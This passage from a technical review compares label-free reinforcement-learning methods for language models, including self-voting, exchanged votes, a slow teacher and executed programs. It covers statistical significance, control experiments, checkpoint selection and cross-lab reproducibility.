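Of Qwen2.5-7B's 3.4-point gain, 2.5 points came from having a separately trained partner at all, even a smaller one from the same family. Rewording the questions added only 0.1 points to its score with a Llama partner. Rewording may help other models more, but for this one it was hardly worth rewriting the training set.

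The method in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2026) estimates rewards with an ensemble of models, balances all-or-nothing rewards against graded ones, and uses disagreement between models to choose which examples to train on.

### How large a gap has to be

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's accuracy is p on a test of n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

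standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score's standard error is 1.8 percentage points at 80% accuracy on 500 questions. The standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.4 times larger because both scores are uncertain. The last column below gives twice the gap's standard error, a common threshold for treating a gap as more than chance.

| Test | Questions | Typical accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed |
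|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 55% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 30% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| AMC | 83 | 50% | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 15% | 6.5 | 18.4 |

In Zhang and colleagues' main results on MATH, exchanged votes scored 81.2% on MATH-500 and self-voting scored 79.8%. That gap of 1.4 points, or seven questions, is too small to show which method is better. The AMC row slightly overstates the noise because the AMC scores average eight attempts per question. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation due to which 83 questions the test contains.

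Two models usually take the same test, so a more sensitive comparison counts only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose the model trained with exchanged votes is right on 34 of these questions and the self-voting model is right on the other 27, which gives the same lead of seven. If neither method were better, the 61 questions would split like coin tosses, and the typical lead would be √61, or about eight. A convincing lead would be about 16 questions, or three points. Papers should publish the result on every question alongside the averages so that readers can make this comparison.

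Neither calculation accounts for the randomness of training. A second run with a different random seed gives a different model and may collapse earlier, later or not at all. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) allows for this by testing 42 combinations of model and benchmark with three seeds each. Its method uses no labels from a second source, but it replaces the plain vote with one that also considers how similar the rollouts' reasoning is and how confident the model was. It improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for self-voting. This 1.3-point lead across that many runs is much better evidence than a 1.4-point lead on a single test.

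### The same questions without the cross-check

A method that adds reworded questions changes both the training data and the source of the labels. A control that uses self-voting on both the original and reworded questions separates the two effects. On the mathematics tests, this control produced much of the gain seen with exchanged votes.

MMLU-Pro allows a clearer comparison because it has so many questions. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 56.93% after self-voting on the original questions, 59.51% after self-voting on both versions, and 59.95% after exchanging votes. The extra questions accounted for 2.6 points of the 3.0-point gain, and the remaining 0.4 is within the noise even on a test of this size.

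Co-RL+ needs a similar control, in which the model that reads reworded questions trains on them using its own votes. Yang and colleagues ran their self-voting baselines only on the original questions. Their paired training without reworded questions partly fills this gap, because Qwen2.5-7B saw the same questions as in the baselines and reached 58.2%, 3.3 points higher than with self-voting.

The answer-key run should also train on the same questions as the label-free run. Wilson and colleagues compare how much of the answer-key gain various label-free methods recover, and they warn that the figure for *TTRL* is too high because *TTRL* trained on the test questions, while its answer-key comparison run trained on the separate MATH training set.

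### The same number of models and samples

Co-RL trains two models while ordinary self-voting trains one, so part of Co-RL's lead could come from the extra compute. Two models can also vote together at test time, which may raise accuracy regardless of how they were trained.

Yang and colleagues controlled for both by training the same two models separately with self-voting on the same questions, and by giving every method eight samples per test question. A single model voted over eight of its own answers, and an ensemble pooled four answers from each of its two models. The first two rows below show averages over three mathematics tests, and the last two show averages over four tests of questions about images.

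| Pair | Self-voting ensemble | Co-RL ensemble | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 64.9 | 66.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7 | 72.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-2B, trained on open-r1 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 2.1 |
| The same pair, trained on MMR1 | 49.2 | 52.3 | 3.1 |

The leads are similar, but the evidence is stronger for the image tests. They have 9,720 questions, so the standard error of those leads is less than one point. For the mathematics tests it is nearly three points, mostly because AMC counts for a third of the average. With the larger mathematics pair, Co-RL led by 1.1 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on MATH-500 and 6.0 on AMC. The AMC lead is only five questions, but it accounts for most of the average lead.

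The single-model scores matter to a trainer who wants only one of the two models. Co-RL improved on self-voting by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The last figure is doubtful because it comes mostly from a self-voting score of 65.7% on GSM8K, while the paper's main table gives 77.9% for the same model and method with one answer per question. A vote over eight answers should do better than a single answer, so the two scores probably come from different checkpoints or prompts.

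Training both models with self-voting is the right control for someone who will use both. Someone who wants only one model could instead use the second model's compute for more rollouts from the first. Yang and colleagues don't test this, but in Bai and colleagues' experiments, doubling the rollouts improved self-voting by about two points on MATH-500.

### The last checkpoint and the best one

Self-voting often peaks early and then collapses, so its score depends on when it is measured. In Zhang and colleagues' main DAPO-14k results, the self-voting scores for Qwen3-4B-Base match the ones labeled "before training collapse" in their appendix. The table lists them alongside the scores after the collapse and the slow teacher's scores.

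| Test | Self-voting, before collapse (main results) | Self-voting, after collapse | Slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4 | 2.8 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K | 64.06 | 4.85 | 91.89 |
| AMC | 40.81 | 1.36 | 48.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.06 | 50.19 | 52.83 |

On MATH-500, the slow teacher leads self-voting by 4.4 points in the published main results. By the end of training, after self-voting has collapsed, the lead is 75 points, assuming the slow teacher's final score is close to its published one, as its stable validation curve suggests.

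They are weaker evidence about the difference at the peak, because a checkpoint from before the collapse is not necessarily the best one. The self-voting score of 64.06% on GSM8K looks low, since the same model reached 90.07% after self-voting on MATH. The DAPO-14k run may have collapsed before the model learned to present its answers consistently, or a better checkpoint may have existed. Part of the slow teacher's 28-point lead on GSM8K could come from the choice of checkpoint.

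If the checkpoint is chosen by its test score, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%. If their scores on 500 questions varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 82.7% on average, by luck alone. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it is similar in size to many of the gains these papers report. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of labelled questions avoids this bias.

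A claim of success should therefore include at least two scores for every method:

- The score at a final step fixed before training is what a trainer without any labelled questions would get.
- The score at the best checkpoint, chosen on separate labelled questions, shows how much the method can teach before it fails.

A third useful score is the one a model gets when training stops by a rule that needs no answer key, such as a sharp fall in the number of different answers across a batch. If self-voting with such a rule scored as well as the slow teacher, a trainer could skip the teacher's rollouts.

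The same rule for choosing checkpoints should apply to every method in the comparison. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with three models, the self-voting score for Granite-3.3-2B comes from its best checkpoint before a collapse. It averages 38.8%, compared with 40.3% for Co-RL and 36.6% for the untrained model. This choice favours self-voting, so Co-RL's 1.5-point lead is a cautious estimate.

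### The same scheme in two laboratories

A method's inventors usually tune it more carefully than the baselines, so results from another group are valuable. Yang and colleagues ran the slow teacher, Co-rewarding-II, as a baseline. Like its inventors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, but they used only the harder levels and 12 rollouts per question instead of eight.

| Set-up | Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
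|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding | None | 69.4 | 24.71 | 15.81 |
| | Answer key | 76.4 | 88.02 | 45.63 |
| | Self-voting | 74.4 | 84.53 | 40.96 |
| | Slow teacher | 73.6 | 89.31 | 42.77 |
| Co-RL | None | 58.6 | 78.8 | 32.4 |
| | Answer key | 76.8 | 88.8 | 45.6 |
| | Self-voting | 74.4 | 86.8 | 38.7 |
| | Slow teacher | 76.2 | 84.8 | 43.2 |

The two groups' scores for answer-key training agree to within a point, which suggests that their tests of trained models are comparable. Their scores for the untrained model on GSM8K were far apart, at 24.71% and 78.8%, probably because the groups used different evaluation software and prompts. Self-voting therefore improved GSM8K by 60 points in one set-up and by 8 in the other, though the final scores were nearly the same. Gains over an untrained model are a poor way to compare results across papers, and a comparison with answer-key training is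 more reliable.

The slow teacher's lead over self-voting did not reproduce well across the two set-ups. On MATH-500, the slow teacher trailed by 0.8 points in the first and led by 1.8 in the second. On GSM8K, it led by 4.8 points in the first and trailed by 2.0 in the second. It led in both only on AMC.

Yang and colleagues' averages over seven tests suggest that the slow teacher may help where self-voting is unstable and reduce accuracy slightly where it is not. The slow teacher trailed self-voting on the two 3B models but led it on the 7B and 8B models, where self-voting collapsed or steadily declined. Four models are too few to be sure, and Zhang and colleagues' own run with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH does not fit the pattern. Self-voting's vote accuracy dropped sharply there after an early peak, yet the slow teacher's published scores trailed self-voting's on three of the four mathematics tests.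 The self-voting scores may come from a checkpoint before the drop.

Other groups have used these schemes as baselines. Ye and colleagues compare their method with exchanged votes, as does *JURY-RL*, and Wang and colleagues include the slow teacher among the methods they analyse.

### The four sources side by side

The compute figures below are relative to self-voting with eight rollouts per question, except the program's, which is relative to the 64 rollouts that Liao and colleagues used.

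| Source of the label | What it needs | Extra cost | Mistakes it can catch | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | A capable model to rewrite each question once | Eight more rollouts per question, which also serve as training data | Misreadings that depend on the wording | Collapsed on DAPO-14k; a rewrite that changes the answer gives a wrong label |
| Slow teacher | A second copy of the weights, which GRPO already keeps | Eight more rollouts per question, used only as votes | Recent drift, such as putting 1 in every box | Cannot by itself reverse a wrong majority present at the start; follows a slow, persistent drift |
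| Separately trained model | A partner of similar ability that fails on different questions | A second model to train, or one round of labelling if the partner is fixed | Mistakes the partner does not share | Both models learn a shared mistake; a confident wrong partner can overrule a learner that is right but unsure |
| Executed program | A model that writes reliable code, and an interpreter | One program per rollout, though fewer rollouts may be enough | Arithmetic slips, and some wrong methods and misreadings | The program repeats the rollout's mistake; a weak verifier copies the rollout's answer; many subjects have nothing to compute |
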